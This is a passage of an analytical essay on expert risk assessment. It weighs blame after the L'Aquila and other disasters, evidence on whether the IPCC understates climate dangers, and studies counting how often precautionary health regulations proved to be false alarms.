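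This closely matches what Scharfstein and Stein's herding model predicts. However, the evaluators relied partly on interviews after the crisis, when economists would look better saying that fear had kept them quiet than admitting they had seen nothing coming. Probably both the fear and the failure to see the crisis coming were common.

The financial crisis was good for the IMF as an institution. Before the crisis, the IMF had been cutting staff because few countries needed its loans. In April 2009, seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, the leaders of the G20 countries agreed to triple its lending resources to $750 billion.

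### When blame follows

The L'Aquila appeals come close to a controlled comparison because all seven defendants were at the same meeting about the same danger. Only the defendant who had told the public not to worry remained convicted. The appeal court had legal reasons for treating him differently, but these were largely based on what he had said on television.

Individual punishment seems to require a date, a place and a reassurance from someone the victims can name. The other cases each lacked at least one of these. Kehoe reassured the public for decades, but nobody could say when or where leaded petrol had harmed a particular person. The financial crisis had a date, but many people contributed to the IMF's optimism, and few households could say they had lost money by relying on it. The harm at Armero had a date and a place, but the reassurance came from several people, and no single expert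 had vouched for the town's safety.

That is a lot to conclude from a few cases, and Italian prosecutors are unusually willing to bring charges after disasters. But the pattern fits the research on omission bias, since De Bernardinis had actively reassured the public rather than staying silent. It also gives assessors who want to avoid blame a reason not to reassure the public, even when reassurance is justified.

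### Blame and overwarning

Manville may have overcorrected after its asbestos bankruptcy. In 1986 it learned of a possible link between its fibreglass and cancer, and labelled the product a possible carcinogen against its lawyers' advice. Le Menestrel and Rode report that about five years later the excess of cancers among fibreglass workers proved too small to justify the label. The World Health Organization's cancer agency also classed glass wool as possibly carcinogenic in the late 1980s, and withdrew that classification in 2001.

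In March 2023 Colombian geologists raised the alert at Nevado del Ruiz to the second-highest level, and the government asked about 2,500 families to leave. Many refused, and the geologists lowered the alert in June without a major eruption. Memories of Armero probably made officials more willing to risk a false alarm, which seems reasonable given what happened there.

The IMF, where no one had faced a court, shows less sign of overcorrection. Its forecasts of world growth were repeatedly too optimistic in the years after 2010. Growth forecasts are not crisis warnings, but an institution that had become afraid of missing bad news would probably have been too pessimistic.

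The best evidence of overwarning comes from Italy. In January 2013, three months after the L'Aquila verdict, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake shook the Garfagnana district of Tuscany. Seismologists told the government that more shocks were possible, local mayors urged people to leave their homes, and thousands spent a night outdoors. No large earthquake came that night. Many Italians blamed the verdict for the false alarm, although one case can't show that they were right.

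After a flood killed people in the Calabrian province of Vibo Valentia in 2006, prosecutors charged civil protection officials with failing to give warning. Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of Italian weather alerts had almost tripled around the time of the trial. They suspect that officials were protecting themselves, much as doctors order unnecessary tests for fear of being sued.

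The trial may not have caused the whole increase, because Italy's alert system was still new and forecasting was improving. Some of the extra alerts may also have been justified. The flood had shown that officials could miss a deadly storm, and they may have been warning too rarely before the trial.

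## Do scientific assessment bodies understate danger?

The IPCC has published a major assessment every five to eight years since 1990, so researchers can compare its early projections with what happened. In 2013 Brysse and colleagues concluded from such comparisons that the IPCC had more often projected too little change than too much, and they blamed scientists' dislike of drama, described earlier. Evidence since then supports them on ice sheets but not on temperature.

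Three groups of authors write each assessment. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects on people and nature, and Working Group III the ways to limit emissions. The hypothesis is mainly about Working Group I.

### The evidence in 2013

Brysse and colleagues relied on four earlier comparisons. In one of them, published in 2007, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf and his colleagues compared projections in the IPCC's 2001 report with measurements. The IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperature rose within the projected range, though near the top of it.

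In 2008, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, included older reports and got a more mixed result. The sea had risen more slowly than the central projection of the first report, but faster than the other two earlier reports projected. The first report had also projected too much warming, while the later ones were about right.

The other two comparisons, both from 2009, came from a US National Research Council committee and an international group of scientists. The international group's report, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, found that Arctic summer ice was shrinking much faster than models had predicted and that rainfall was increasing faster than expected in already wet places.

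All four comparisons include the same underestimate of sea level rise. Brysse and colleagues describe *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* as independent confirmation of the 2007 paper, but Rahmstorf was an author of both. They also mention an exception, in which the IPCC was slightly more forceful than a 2010 review by ten experts on whether hurricanes were getting stronger.

Brysse and her co-author Jessica O'Reilly also interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin told them that for many climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in IPCC reports. Neil Harris thought that every report had given too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities. Although both men were ozone specialists, their remarks are useful because they are about what scientists believed but didn't publish, which comparing reports with outcomes can't reveal.

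A general fear of being wrong can't explain errors that lean one way, because it would produce errors in both directions. Brysse and colleagues reject on the same grounds the economist Ross Garnaut's suggestion that scientists don't like to stray far from their colleagues' average. But if the average is too low, estimates close to it will be too low as well. Successive IPCC reports also used similar ice-sheet models, so three low projections in a row may be closer to one shared mistake than to three independent ones.

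### Sea level in the 2007 report

Sea level rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the sea. By 2007 scientists could calculate the expansion and melting reasonably well, but not how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica would slide. Satellites had shown parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models allowed. If the West Antarctic ice sheet broke up, it could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia.

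Brysse and colleagues describe four options the authors had. The authors could have used the existing models and explained their faults. They could have estimated the ice flow by several simpler methods and published all the results, but those methods were new and other scientists had not yet reviewed them. They could have left out any change in the flow and called their total a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option and assumed that ice would keep sliding into the sea at about its recent rate.

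This gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, compared with the end of the twentieth century. Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, set it beside the ranges from other reports:

| IPCC report | Projected rise this century (metres) | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31 to 1.10 | Extremes |
| 1996 | 0.13 to 0.94 | Extremes |
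| 2001 | 0.09 to 0.88 | Extremes |
| 2007 | 0.18 to 0.59 | 5th to 95th percentile |
| 2013 | 0.26 to 0.82 | At least a 66% chance |

Some of the drop in 2007 comes from the change in what the range covers. In 2013 the range covered an even smaller share of the possible outcomes, but its top figure rose again, mainly because the projections now allowed for faster ice flow.

The IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* did mention what it had left out. It gives an example in which ice flow speeds up in line with global temperature, adding 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the top of the range. It also says that larger values could not be excluded and that it could not give an upper bound. Garner and colleagues point out that people tend to drop such caveats when they quote the headline numbers.

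Stefan Rahmstorf (2010), in *Sealevelgate*, thought the IPCC's top figure for sea level rise, 59 centimetres, was too low even without faster ice flow. He noted that the IPCC's highest scenario allowed for 6.4°C of warming, but the 59 centimetres assumed only 5.2°C. Correcting this adds about 15 centimetres, and extending the projection from 2095 to 2100 adds another 5, for a total of 79. The sea had also risen 50% more over the previous 40 years than the models predicted. Increasing the total by half to account for this gives 119 centimetres.

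The last step is the most doubtful, because it assumes that the models will fall short by the same proportion in future. Rahmstorf also had a stake in the argument, since he had developed a rival method that projects sea level from its past relationship with temperature. In 2013 the IPCC had little confidence in such projections, but it had moved much of the way towards his position, giving a likely rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 for the highest emissions. Nobody will know until the 2090s whether 59 centimetres was too low.

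### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In the same 2007 assessment, Working Group II wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The claim was badly wrong and came from a report by the campaign group WWF. According to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*, the glaciologist Graham Cogley believed that the date came from misreading a 1996 document that gave the year as 2350.

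Reviewers had given the authors a chance to catch the mistake. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published the exchanges in *Climate change assessments* (2010). The sentence after the 2035 claim said that the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, and one reviewer asked how they could shrink to that size if they had disappeared. In a note on this comment, the authors wrote that they had missed it. Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler, cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of it.

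The claim did not reach the summary that governments read. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, points out that Working Group I had a valid chapter on glaciers in the same assessment. The error drew wide attention only in late 2009. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) expressed regret that its authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. In March, the IPCC and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review of how the IPCC worked.

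The low sea-level range led to no such review. Some scientists criticised it in journals, but Rahmstorf wrote that otherwise "nobody cared". He asked readers to imagine that the IPCC had made similar mistakes in the other direction and projected 3 metres. He was sure the IPCC would never have published that figure, and that there would have been an uproar if it had.

The two cases fit the idea that people punish false alarms more than missed warnings, but they differ in other ways that could explain the reaction. The glacier claim broke the IPCC's own rules and was plainly false. The sea-level range was a debatable judgement with a caveat attached, and three scientists who had worked on the 2007 assessment told O'Reilly that it was the best they could have made at the time. Rahmstorf argues that the sea-level range is the worse problem because leading experts chose the low figure after long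 deliberation and put it in the summary. He may be right, but a wrong date is much easier for journalists to explain than a questionable assumption about ice flow.

The timing also differed. In November 2009 somebody released hacked emails between climate scientists, and critics said they showed researchers manipulating data. The IPCC was already under attack when the glacier story broke, as Marlowe Hood reported for AFP in January 2010. Critics were also accusing it of overstating the link between warming and the cost of natural disasters. Its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, had made things worse by dismissing an Indian government report on the glaciers as "voodoo science", according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"*. Public confidence in climate science fell in Britain and the United States around this time, but polls can't show how much of the fall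 was due to the glacier error. Columbia Journalism Review's *MIA on the IPCC* found that the American press had hardly covered the story.

The glacier and sea-level cases can show only that an overstatement contributed to an inquiry, while a possible understatement of a more important figure did not. A better test would compare two equally careless errors, one alarming and one reassuring, discovered in the same month.

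The inquiry may still have made the IPCC more cautious. It recommended stricter checks on unpublished sources, which would have caught the glacier error but not the low sea-level range. It also advised authors to give numerical probabilities only when they had enough evidence. This advice is sensible, but it resembles the reasoning that kept faster ice flow out of the 2007 range.

### Caution or a preference for numbers?

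The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence for least drama "weak tea". He thinks the examples show that scientists prefer quantities they can calculate, and that the failed Arctic ozone warning of 1992 mainly shows the need for better caveats on forecasts that depend on the weather. He also points out that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a reticent scientist won't admit to being reticent.

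Schmidt adds that plenty of scientists are happy to make dramatic predictions. Some extended a curve to forecast that Arctic summer ice would vanish within a few years. He criticised them because their forecasts had no physical basis, and he says fear of drama played no part.

The 2007 report gives him some support. It listed as a key uncertainty the lack of models for some processes that could make the ice sheets slide much faster. It also left out the reassuring possibility that the recent speed-up might die away. That would have lowered the projection by only 0.02 metres, while a speed-up in line with temperature would have raised the top of the range by 0.1 to 0.2 metres. So a rule of leaving out whatever couldn't be calculated would have produced a low figure even if nobody involved was averse to drama.

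But a preference for numbers doesn't explain why they rejected the third option, since calling the same total a probable lower bound required no further calculation. They said something similar in their caveat, but less prominently. Perhaps they thought "lower bound" would mislead people, since the sea might rise less than they projected if emissions fell quickly.

In a comment under Schmidt's article, Rahmstorf mostly agreed with it but thought that scientists who make dramatic predictions are exceptions. He argued that a scientist who speaks out risks ridicule from colleagues, and that large groups tend to settle on the least that everyone can accept. Brysse and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger in groups than in individuals. Garner and colleagues' database of 74 studies offers some evidence for this, since most of its upper estimates for high emissions were above the IPCC's.

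That comparison is imperfect because the IPCC often gave a narrower range than the individual studies, so its top figure would be lower even if everyone agreed on the odds. Journals may also prefer studies with striking results. However, Garner and colleagues cite a survey in which most experts expected more sea-level rise than the IPCC's likely range, which fits Shanklin's remark about private best guesses.

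### Where the IPCC has erred the other way

In 1990 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued as usual. The actual rate since then has been closer to 0.2°C. Much of the difference arose because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the IPCC had assumed, as the Soviet economy collapsed and governments phased out CFCs, which trap heat as well as destroying ozone. To the extent that the CFC phase-out reduced warming, the projection was too high because governments had acted on warnings about ozone.

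Working Group II may also lean towards alarm. The InterAcademy Council found that the group's 2007 authors had expressed high confidence in some statements with little supporting evidence. It also cited a Dutch government agency's finding that the summary for policymakers emphasised harmful effects more than the full report did, an approach the participating governments had agreed to. An organisation that is too cautious about physical changes can evidently still lack caution about their consequences.

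The choice of emissions scenario matters at least as much as the physics. Brysse and colleagues counted the emissions of the 2000s, which were close to the IPCC's highest scenarios, as a sign of underestimation. More recently, critics have complained that researchers rely too much on RCP8.5, a scenario that many papers have presented as what will happen without climate policy. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that presenting it this way was misleading, because the scenario requires coal use to increase more than fivefold by 2100.

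Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied the same year that total emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 very closely. That is a reasonable defence of using that scenario for the next few decades, but not for 2100, when most of the frightening results occur. The IPCC's 2021 report gave emissions that high a low likelihood. If the IPCC underestimated how much the sea rises for each degree of warming but researchers assumed too much warming, the two errors would partly cancel out.

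### Comparisons since 2020

The most thorough check on temperature projections came from Hausfather, Schmidt and two other scientists in 2020. They tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the first four IPCC reports. Ten matched the warming that followed, and the number rose to 14 after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Some of the misses were too high and others too low, which gives little support to the idea that scientists err on the side of least drama.

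Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* summarises a 2025 paper in which Torbjörn Törnqvist and his colleagues checked the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 1996 report. That report appeared soon after satellites began measuring the height of the oceans. It projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by 9. But it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets, the part that worries scientists most, by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, the report must have overestimated the other contributions by more than a centimetre, so the projection was good partly by luck.

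This is a much better score than in the 2007 comparison, largely because the 1996 report projected a faster rise than the 2001 report. People can therefore support either conclusion, that the IPCC understates sea-level rise or that it doesn't, by choosing which report to compare with observations.

Newer projections have also done well so far. Camargo and colleagues, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (2026), found that the IPCC's regional projections agreed with satellite measurements, within the 90% confidence interval, over 96% of the ocean's area. The projections of total sea-level rise were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The projections of the part caused by changes in the mass of water in the ocean tended to be too high.

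One of the best examples from 2013 of scientists understating danger is now weaker. Arctic summer ice reached a record low in 2012, which seemed to confirm that models had greatly underestimated the loss of ice. Mark England and his colleagues reported in 2025 that September ice had shown no statistically significant decline over the previous two decades. They think natural variation has temporarily offset the effect of warming. If so, natural variation could also explain some of the rapid loss before 2012.

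The IPCC's 2021 report shows that a less dramatic choice can have a good scientific reason. Several of the newest climate models projected much more warming than older ones, and the IPCC gave them less weight because many of them also exaggerated the warming that had already happened. A historian who knew only that the IPCC had played down its most alarming models might easily have counted this as another case of least drama.

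These comparisons mostly test central estimates, while a decision about whether to warn often depends on unlikely extremes. The IPCC's 2013 range for sea-level rise under the highest emissions left roughly a one-in-six chance of a rise above 0.98 metres. The IPCC noted that unstable ice in Antarctica could add up to several tenths of a metre, but didn't say how likely that was. Someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station might want to plan for a rise with a 1% chance, but would not have known how high that was. In 2021 the IPCC added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

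Outcomes are a poor test of whether assessors take unlikely extremes seriously enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet will collapse this century. An assessment that ignored the possibility would be badly flawed, yet there is a 95% chance that its projections would look fine in 2100.

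## How often has precautionary regulation proved to be a false alarm?

The precautionary principle holds that authorities should act against a serious suspected danger without waiting for full proof. Critics fear that it will lead governments to keep regulating dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four, or about 5%, as real false alarms. The sociologist Allan Mazur checked 31 American health warnings raised between 1948 and 1971 and judged 13 of them, or 42%, to be false.

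Both figures could be right, because one is the share of accusations of needless regulation that proved correct and the other is the share of warnings that proved false. Nobody seems to have measured the share of precautionary regulations that proved needless.

### Eighty-eight accusations

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reported four false positives among 88 cases. The 2013 chapter repeats that count, so it is not an independent test.

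The researchers found the cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", following up references, and interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books supplied most of the examples. The list cites one of them, *Facts Versus Fears*, for 28 of the 88 cases. The American Council on Science and Health, which has taken money from industry, published that book.

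The researchers then checked whether each case met their definition of a regulatory false positive, which required official action followed by strong evidence that there was no risk. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as action, but adding a substance to a list of chemicals of concern did not.

To judge the evidence, Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies such as WHO. If there was no recent review, they turned to national bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and only then to articles in scientific journals. If the reviewers disagreed about whether there was a risk, Hansen and Tickner usually didn't call the case a false positive, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

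Their full list divides as follows:

| Category | Cases | Reason for placing a case there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Authorities took no action | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one danger and left out others | Nuclear power |
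| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one risk could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Authorities acted, and the risk was absent | Saccharin |

Some of these categories overlap. A rule against a danger that doesn't exist can also create a new danger, so calling a case a trade-off doesn't establish whether the original danger was real.

Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, which had killed only nine people through commercially cured meat in the United States and Canada since 1899. But in the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. The US Department of Agriculture therefore made bacon producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell by about four-fifths, with no loss of protection against botulism.

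Hansen and Tickner call this smart management of risks, which seems right, but then the case looks more like a real risk that regulators handled well than a trade-off. The WHO's cancer agency has since classified processed meat as a cause of bowel cancer, and nitrosamines are among the suspected reasons.

The argument about nuclear power is weaker. Critics such as John Graham say that excessive fear stopped Americans building reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders had collapsed earlier. By late 1975 power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors, as borrowing became more expensive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. This is good evidence that the accident didn't start the decline. But Hansen and Tickner also count the high price of nuclear electricity, which is not a danger, among the other concerns that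 critics overlooked. They mention Graham's point that the country came to depend on fossil fuels instead, but don't weigh the harm those fuels did.

### The four they accepted

In 1977 Canadian researchers reported that the sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats. The FDA proposed a ban, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. Later research suggested that very high doses form crystals in a rat's urine, which injure the bladder in a way that doesn't happen in people. Congress dropped the label in 2000.

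Hansen and Tickner think the label was justified at the time, because nobody could have known that saccharin would cause bladder cancer only in rats, and that is a fair defence of the people who made the decision. They suggest that false positives may do less lasting harm than missed dangers because over-regulation "can be quickly caught", but the saccharin label lasted 23 years. Canada stopped allowing saccharin as a food additive in 1977 and didn't allow it again until 2014.

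They also argue that needless regulation can encourage innovation, and give the development of other sweeteners as an example. The saccharin scare may have helped sales of aspartame, the best known of these, but it can't have prompted its invention, because a chemist discovered aspartame in 1965 and the FDA first approved it in 1974.

Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. The FDA approved it for canned bacon in 1963, then withdrew approval in 1968 because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. WHO concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at doses of up to 10 kilograys was safe. The FDA then reviewed more than 400 animal studies and found that only five were good enough by themselves to support the safety of irradiated food. It allowed irradiation of spices in 1983, and later of fruit, vegetables, meat and eggs.

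Some scientists still doubted that irradiated food was safe, because irradiating fat produces chemicals called cyclobutanones, and one of these damaged genetic material in laboratory tests. But the researchers had not confirmed the purity of their sample, and later official reviews continued to find irradiated food safe.

The delay may have been expensive. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs, and that treating 10% of poultry could save up to $50 million a year. But many consumers didn't want irradiated food even after the FDA allowed it, so regulators were responsible for only part of the loss. Better hygiene in slaughterhouses could also have prevented some of the same illnesses.

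Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop in 1970 because most farmers had planted genetically similar hybrids. The Department of Agriculture expected the blight to return in 1971 and decided that farmers should plant more corn to make up for the losses. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather was different.

The danger was therefore real but smaller than officials had feared. The case also does not seem to fit the definition, which covers only risks from an *activity*, because the risk came from a fungus. The same objection applies to the fourth case, the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, which was a response to a flu virus. A strict reading would leave only the saccharin and irradiation cases.

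Irradiation is also a doubtful false positive. Hansen and Tickner call it one only for consumers' health, because they could not rule out dangers to workers or from terrorists. Elsewhere on the list, a second danger of this kind was enough to disqualify a case entirely.

### Were the real risks real?

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the attempt to count needless regulations but objected that many of the "real" risks were highly uncertain. Cox has done paid work for industry, and Tickner has long argued for the precautionary principle, so neither side was neutral on the question.

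Cox argues that the study treated several kinds of weak evidence as proof of danger. It sometimes took regulators' deliberately high estimates of risk as the true values, and sometimes took a statistical link between an exposure and a disease as proof that the exposure caused the disease. It also counted the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real. Criteria like these could lead the researchers to classify a false alarm as a real risk, which would explain why they found so few false alarms.

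One of his examples is dioxin, a poisonous by-product of chemical manufacturing. He says the study accepted assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the risk was real. The example fits Times Beach, a Missouri town where a contractor had sprayed contaminated oil on the roads to keep down the dust. The federal government bought out the town in 1983. Vernon Houk, the federal health official who had recommended moving the residents, said in 1991 that he no longer thought the move had been necessary.

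Dioxin is still dangerous despite Houk's change of mind, and WHO's cancer agency classes its most toxic form as a human carcinogen. But that danger doesn't by itself justify evacuating a particular town. Hansen and Tickner say critics fear both the over-regulation of minor risks and the regulation of non-existent ones, but their definition of a false positive covers only non-existent risks. Under that definition, a hugely expensive rule against a tiny but real risk would count as a success for precaution.

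The Scientific Alliance, a British group sceptical of much environmental regulation, makes a similar point in an article for Cambridge Network. It accepts that asbestos is dangerous but complains that a blanket ban makes householders treat old ceiling coatings containing very little asbestos as hazardous waste. The method used for the 88 cases could not detect this kind of problem, whether or not the example is a good one.

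Their classification of acid rain as a "real" risk shows how little evidence they required. An American government programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. That harm was enough for them to count the risk as real, but it did not show that the regulation was worth its cost.

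The American controls on acid rain seem to have been well worth their cost, though mostly because they cut the fine particles that people breathe. Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated in 2005 that the benefits would exceed $100 billion a year by 2010, against costs of about $3 billion. So a regulation can be well worth having even if the danger that prompted it was smaller than people thought.

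Hansen and colleagues replied to Cox in the same journal issue. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that deciding whether a risk is large enough to matter is partly a policy judgement. They say they made their classification as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it, and they remain confident that the literature contains few genuine false positives.

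That is a reasonable answer to the charge of subjectivity, but it doesn't justify the criteria. They also relied heavily on reviews by regulators and public health agencies. If an agency builds caution into its estimates, using those estimates to check whether agencies are too cautious is partly circular.

Still, Cox calls many of the risks uncertain, not false. If he is right about six of the 28 risks counted as real, and they move to the unresolved group, the share of false positives among the settled cases rises only from 4 in 32 (12.5%) to 4 in 26 (about 15%). The larger effect is to increase the number of unresolved cases.

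### What has become of the unresolved cases

The 32 unresolved cases outnumber those in any other category. If all of them proved to be regulatory false positives, false positives would make up 36 (56%) of the 64 cases classed as either real risks or false positives. If all of them proved to be real risks, the share would be 4 in 64, or 6%. We can therefore learn very little about the share from this study until somebody settles these cases.

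The question of whether mobile phones are harmful is now much closer to being settled. Hansen and Tickner cited reviews that found no evidence of harm in the first ten years of use but too little evidence about longer use. In 2024 a WHO-commissioned review of 63 studies, led by Ken Karipidis, concluded that phones probably don't cause brain tumours, even in people who have used them for ten years or more. A companion review of animal experiments found evidence of tumours in male rats, which is a little like the early history of saccharin.

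If phones are safe, the case would count as an unregulated alarm in most countries, because few governments restricted phones for fear of cancer. It would count as a regulatory false positive in Belgium, which in 2014 banned the sale of phones designed for children under seven.

The FDA's severe restriction of silicone breast implants in 1992 may have been a false alarm. The agency feared that leaking silicone might cause autoimmune diseases, but in 1999 the US Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that it did. The FDA allowed the implants back on general sale in 2006. A large study in 2019 again reported links with some autoimmune diseases, but the FDA disputed its methods.

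Meanwhile, doctors had discovered that some implants, mostly those with a textured surface, can cause a rare lymphoma. This was not the danger the FDA had feared in 1992. The definition of a false positive refers to "the risk originally suspected", so the restriction probably counts as one. But someone could cite the lymphoma to move the case into the group of cases where risk was defined too narrowly, as happened with nuclear power.

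Cyclamates, another group of sweeteners, are perhaps the strongest candidate for a false alarm. The United States banned them around 1970 after rats developed bladder tumours. In 1985 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence did not show that cyclamate causes cancer by itself, though it might help other substances to do so. European countries allow it within limits, but the American ban remains in place.

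If breast implants and cyclamates were the only cases reclassified as false positives, false positives would rise from 4 of 32 settled cases to 6 of 34, or about 18%.

The Scientific Alliance complained particularly about the classification of genetically modified crops as unresolved. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. In 2016 the American National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. That makes the freeze look needless as a protection for consumers, but some governments were also worried about wildlife and about genes spreading to other plants. A single verdict on "genetically modified organisms" is probably impossible. (The Alliance also said that the chapter treats the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine as unresolved, which is wrong. The list has it as an unregulated alarm.)

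Other alarms on the list have gained support since 2013. One was about baby bottles containing bisphenol A, a chemical used to make hard plastic. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the amount it considers safe to consume by a factor of 20,000, and the European Union has since banned the chemical from most materials that touch food. Experts still disagree, and the US Food and Drug Administration considers the uses it permits safe.

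The strangest entry on the list is mad cow disease and its human form, which had killed more than 170 people in Britain by 2013. By then, few scientists doubted that people had caught it by eating infected beef, and the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume treats the episode as a missed warning. The uncertainty may have been about whether particular measures were necessary, but nothing on the list indicates this.

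Unresolved cases may also be more likely than settled ones to be false alarms. One strong study can show that a substance is harmful, but showing that it is harmless usually takes many studies over many years. Hansen and Tickner point out that WHO's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A count of settled cases therefore tends to include real dangers sooner than false alarms.

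### Thirty-one warnings, a generation later

Mazur avoided some of these problems by starting from a list made for a different purpose, Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of public controversies over technology. He took 31 health warnings from it and checked what scientists had concluded in the decades since. He found that 18 had been valid and 13 had not.

Lawless chose his cases because they had caused public controversy, before anyone could be sure how most of them would turn out. His list is therefore much less likely to favour either side than a list of complaints about over-regulation. But it leaves out warnings that attracted little attention and dangers that nobody warned about. With only 31 warnings, the true share of false ones could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths, even if the warnings were a random sample.

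Mazur mainly wanted to know whether people could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the start. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that he found two useful signs. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaign groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares.

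Warnings that journalists or campaigners had worked hard to publicise were as likely to be true as those that received routine coverage. Heavy news coverage was therefore not a good reason to dismiss a warning in these cases.

The most famous warning of the period was an exception to both rules. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT. She had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist and a citizen. Her readers also remembered two recent alarms, a true one about the drug thalidomide and one about weedkiller on cranberries, which Mazur considers false. As *Resources* puts it, "the odds aren't a reliable guide to specific cases".

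Mazur's signs for telling valid warnings from false ones are plausible, but they need to be tested on cases that weren't used to find them. Grantome, a database of research grants, summarizes what appears to be the same project. The plan was to judge which warnings had been valid and then search the cases for signs that distinguished them. Anyone who searches 31 cases for patterns will probably find some, whether or not they hold for other cases.

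Even if scientists' warnings are right more often than those from officials and campaigners, the difference may not change what a government should do. Suppose that half of the 31 warnings came from scientists and half from the other two groups, and that the scientists were right twice as often. About 77% of the scientists' warnings and 39% of the others would then have been right, given that 58% were true overall. A 39% chance of a serious danger is still far above a warning threshold of 1% or 10%. The source of a warning would then be most useful for deciding which dangers to investigate first.

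### The same warnings, with different verdicts

Hansen and Tickner named Mazur as a source for seven entries on their list of alleged false positives, so they evidently thought he had judged those warnings false. They accepted none of the seven as a regulatory false positive. They classed mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate (MSG) as real risks, and Chemical Mace and laundry detergents as unregulated alarms. They classed the detergent ingredient NTA as a trade-off, waste from taconite mining as a case of too narrow a definition, and the cranberry scare as unresolved.

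It may be defensible to call the FDA's limit on mercury in tuna either a false alarm or a reasonable precaution. In December 1970 the agency had nearly a million cans of tuna withdrawn because they exceeded the limit. Scientists then found about as much mercury in museum specimens of tuna caught several decades earlier, so recent pollution was not to blame. Nobody showed that eating canned tuna had poisoned Americans, and the FDA doubled its limit in 1979.

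But mercury in fish can be deadly. At Minamata in Japan, a chemical factory discharged mercury into the bay and poisoned thousands of people who ate the local fish and shellfish. The European Environment Agency volume that contains the count of 88 cases also has a chapter on Minamata. Health authorities still advise pregnant women not to eat swordfish.

Mazur took his cases from a list of news controversies, so he was presumably judging the scare over American tuna, whereas Hansen and Tickner seem to have judged the general hazard of mercury in fish. Broader warnings are harder to prove false. For example, a warning that a particular tin of tuna will harm someone can be wrong even though mercury in fish can harm people.

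It is harder to argue that MSG is a real risk. Scientists became alarmed in 1969 when injections of it damaged the brains of newborn mice, and manufacturers removed it from baby food. Later trials found no consistent effect at the amounts people normally eat, although a large dose on an empty stomach may give some people a brief headache or flushing. If that is enough to make a risk "real", Cox's criticism of the criteria has some merit.

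In November 1959, the American health secretary announced that part of the cranberry crop contained traces of a weedkiller that caused thyroid cancer in rats, and sales collapsed just before Thanksgiving. WHO's cancer agency decided in 2001 that it could not classify the weedkiller as a cause of cancer in humans, partly because the chemical caused the rats' tumours by disrupting their thyroid hormones. People who ask whether traces on cranberries were likely to give anybody cancer would probably call the scare a false alarm, though anyone who wants positive proof of safety can call it unresolved.

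### From 5% to 42%

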